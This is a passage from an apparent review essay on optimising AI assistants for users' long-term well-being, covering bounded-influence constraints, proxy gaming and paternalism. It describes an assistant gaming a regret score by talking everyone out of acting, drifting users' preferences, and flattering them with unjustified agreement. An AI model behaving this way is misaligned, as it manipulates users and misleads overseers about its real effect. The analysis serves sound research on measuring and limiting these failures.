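| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, the person would not prefer a readily available alternative | A year later, the user doesn't wish that the assistant had mentioned the rent |
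| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under a chosen baseline | Daily encouragement doesn't turn a hobbyist into someone set on resigning |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | The user's sales forecast is no less accurate than before |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When it is unclear what the person wants, the system keeps options open | The assistant suggests selling at weekends before giving notice |

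Bounded influence addresses the person who no longer regrets anything. If Δ(t) is the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, the constraint requires

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B in total

Suppose a user's wish to quit, on a scale of 0 to 100, would have stayed at 52 without the assistant. With the assistant, it rises to 55, 60 and 66 over three weeks. The gaps from 52 are 3, 8 and 14, which add up to 25. The total is within a limit of 30, but the last gap exceeds a limit of 10 for any one step.

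The result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor, while elsewhere it might be minimal intervention. A developer would probably have to estimate the gap by comparing groups of users, but averages can hide opposite changes. If half the users became desperate to quit and half became terrified of quitting, the average might not change.

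Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to represent preferences and where to set the limits, and they report no experiment. They discuss a stricter rule, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, that an AI should act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule would probably forbid almost everything, including telling the user about the rent, since some future version of the user might have preferred not to know.

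### Whether a well-being score can be gamed

A well-being score is still a proxy, and training can overoptimise it like any other. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, only people who bought something could return it, so an assistant that talked everyone out of buying would have had a regret rate of zero. An assistant trained to minimise regret about starting furniture businesses might likewise discourage everyone from starting one. Users who would have succeeded would never find out, so they would have nothing specific to regret. The shopping study had a second measure that guards against this, which scored buying nothing at 0 and a good purchase at up to 1, but such a measure is seldom available outside a study.

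Missing replies can distort the score even if the assistant does nothing wrong. Suppose 100 users quit their jobs and half of them regret it. If 30 of the satisfied users answer the follow-up but only 10 of those with regrets do, 75 per cent of the replies will report no regrets. A company with such good results to publish would have little reason to seek the missing replies.

Denton and colleagues describe how this happened with recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Researchers and platforms realised that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests and began to optimise for long-term value. But they mostly measured long-term value by whether people kept coming back, which can reward addictive products.

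Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for stand-ins such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits for that effect. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rather measure nothing, but it supports testing models on well-being scores more strongly than training on them. A test is most informative when nobody has optimised the model for it, as with the exam in Bastani's school experiment. A developer could therefore train on one set of follow-up questions and use another only for checking, along with records such as savings or hours worked where users agree to share them. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to repeat the same tests after each major update and to set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, so that a high well-being score can't make up for them.

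### Whether these remedies are paternalistic

All these remedies sometimes favour an answer the user would have voted against, so someone who thinks people are entitled to what they choose may object even if the remedies work. The objection is weakest against AI critics and hindsight, which give raters more information but still let them judge. It is stronger against a written standard or a well-being score, because somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. Denton and colleagues stress that ideas of well-being differ between cultures, and that any long-term approach must state whose welfare it serves and by which values.

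Anderson and colleagues try to meet the objection by making the mode voluntary. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. A coach might tell the user with the furniture plan that, at the prices they gave, the workshop would use up their savings before it paid them a salary. It might then suggest testing demand first. If the user still wanted a resignation letter, the coach would write it. This is less paternalistic than silently adjusting the advice to produce the result the assistant predicts is best.

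Letting users choose a mode doesn't settle every case. A user with present bias may pick the coach on Sunday and switch to a more agreeable assistant on Monday, just when the coach would have been useful. An instant switch always gives the user what they want on Monday, so a company that adds a delay is favoring what they wanted on Sunday. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels also steer people, and want companies to audit both. The people most drawn to flattery may also be the least likely to choose a coach, and if the mode is voluntary, they are left with the assistant trained on other people's votes.
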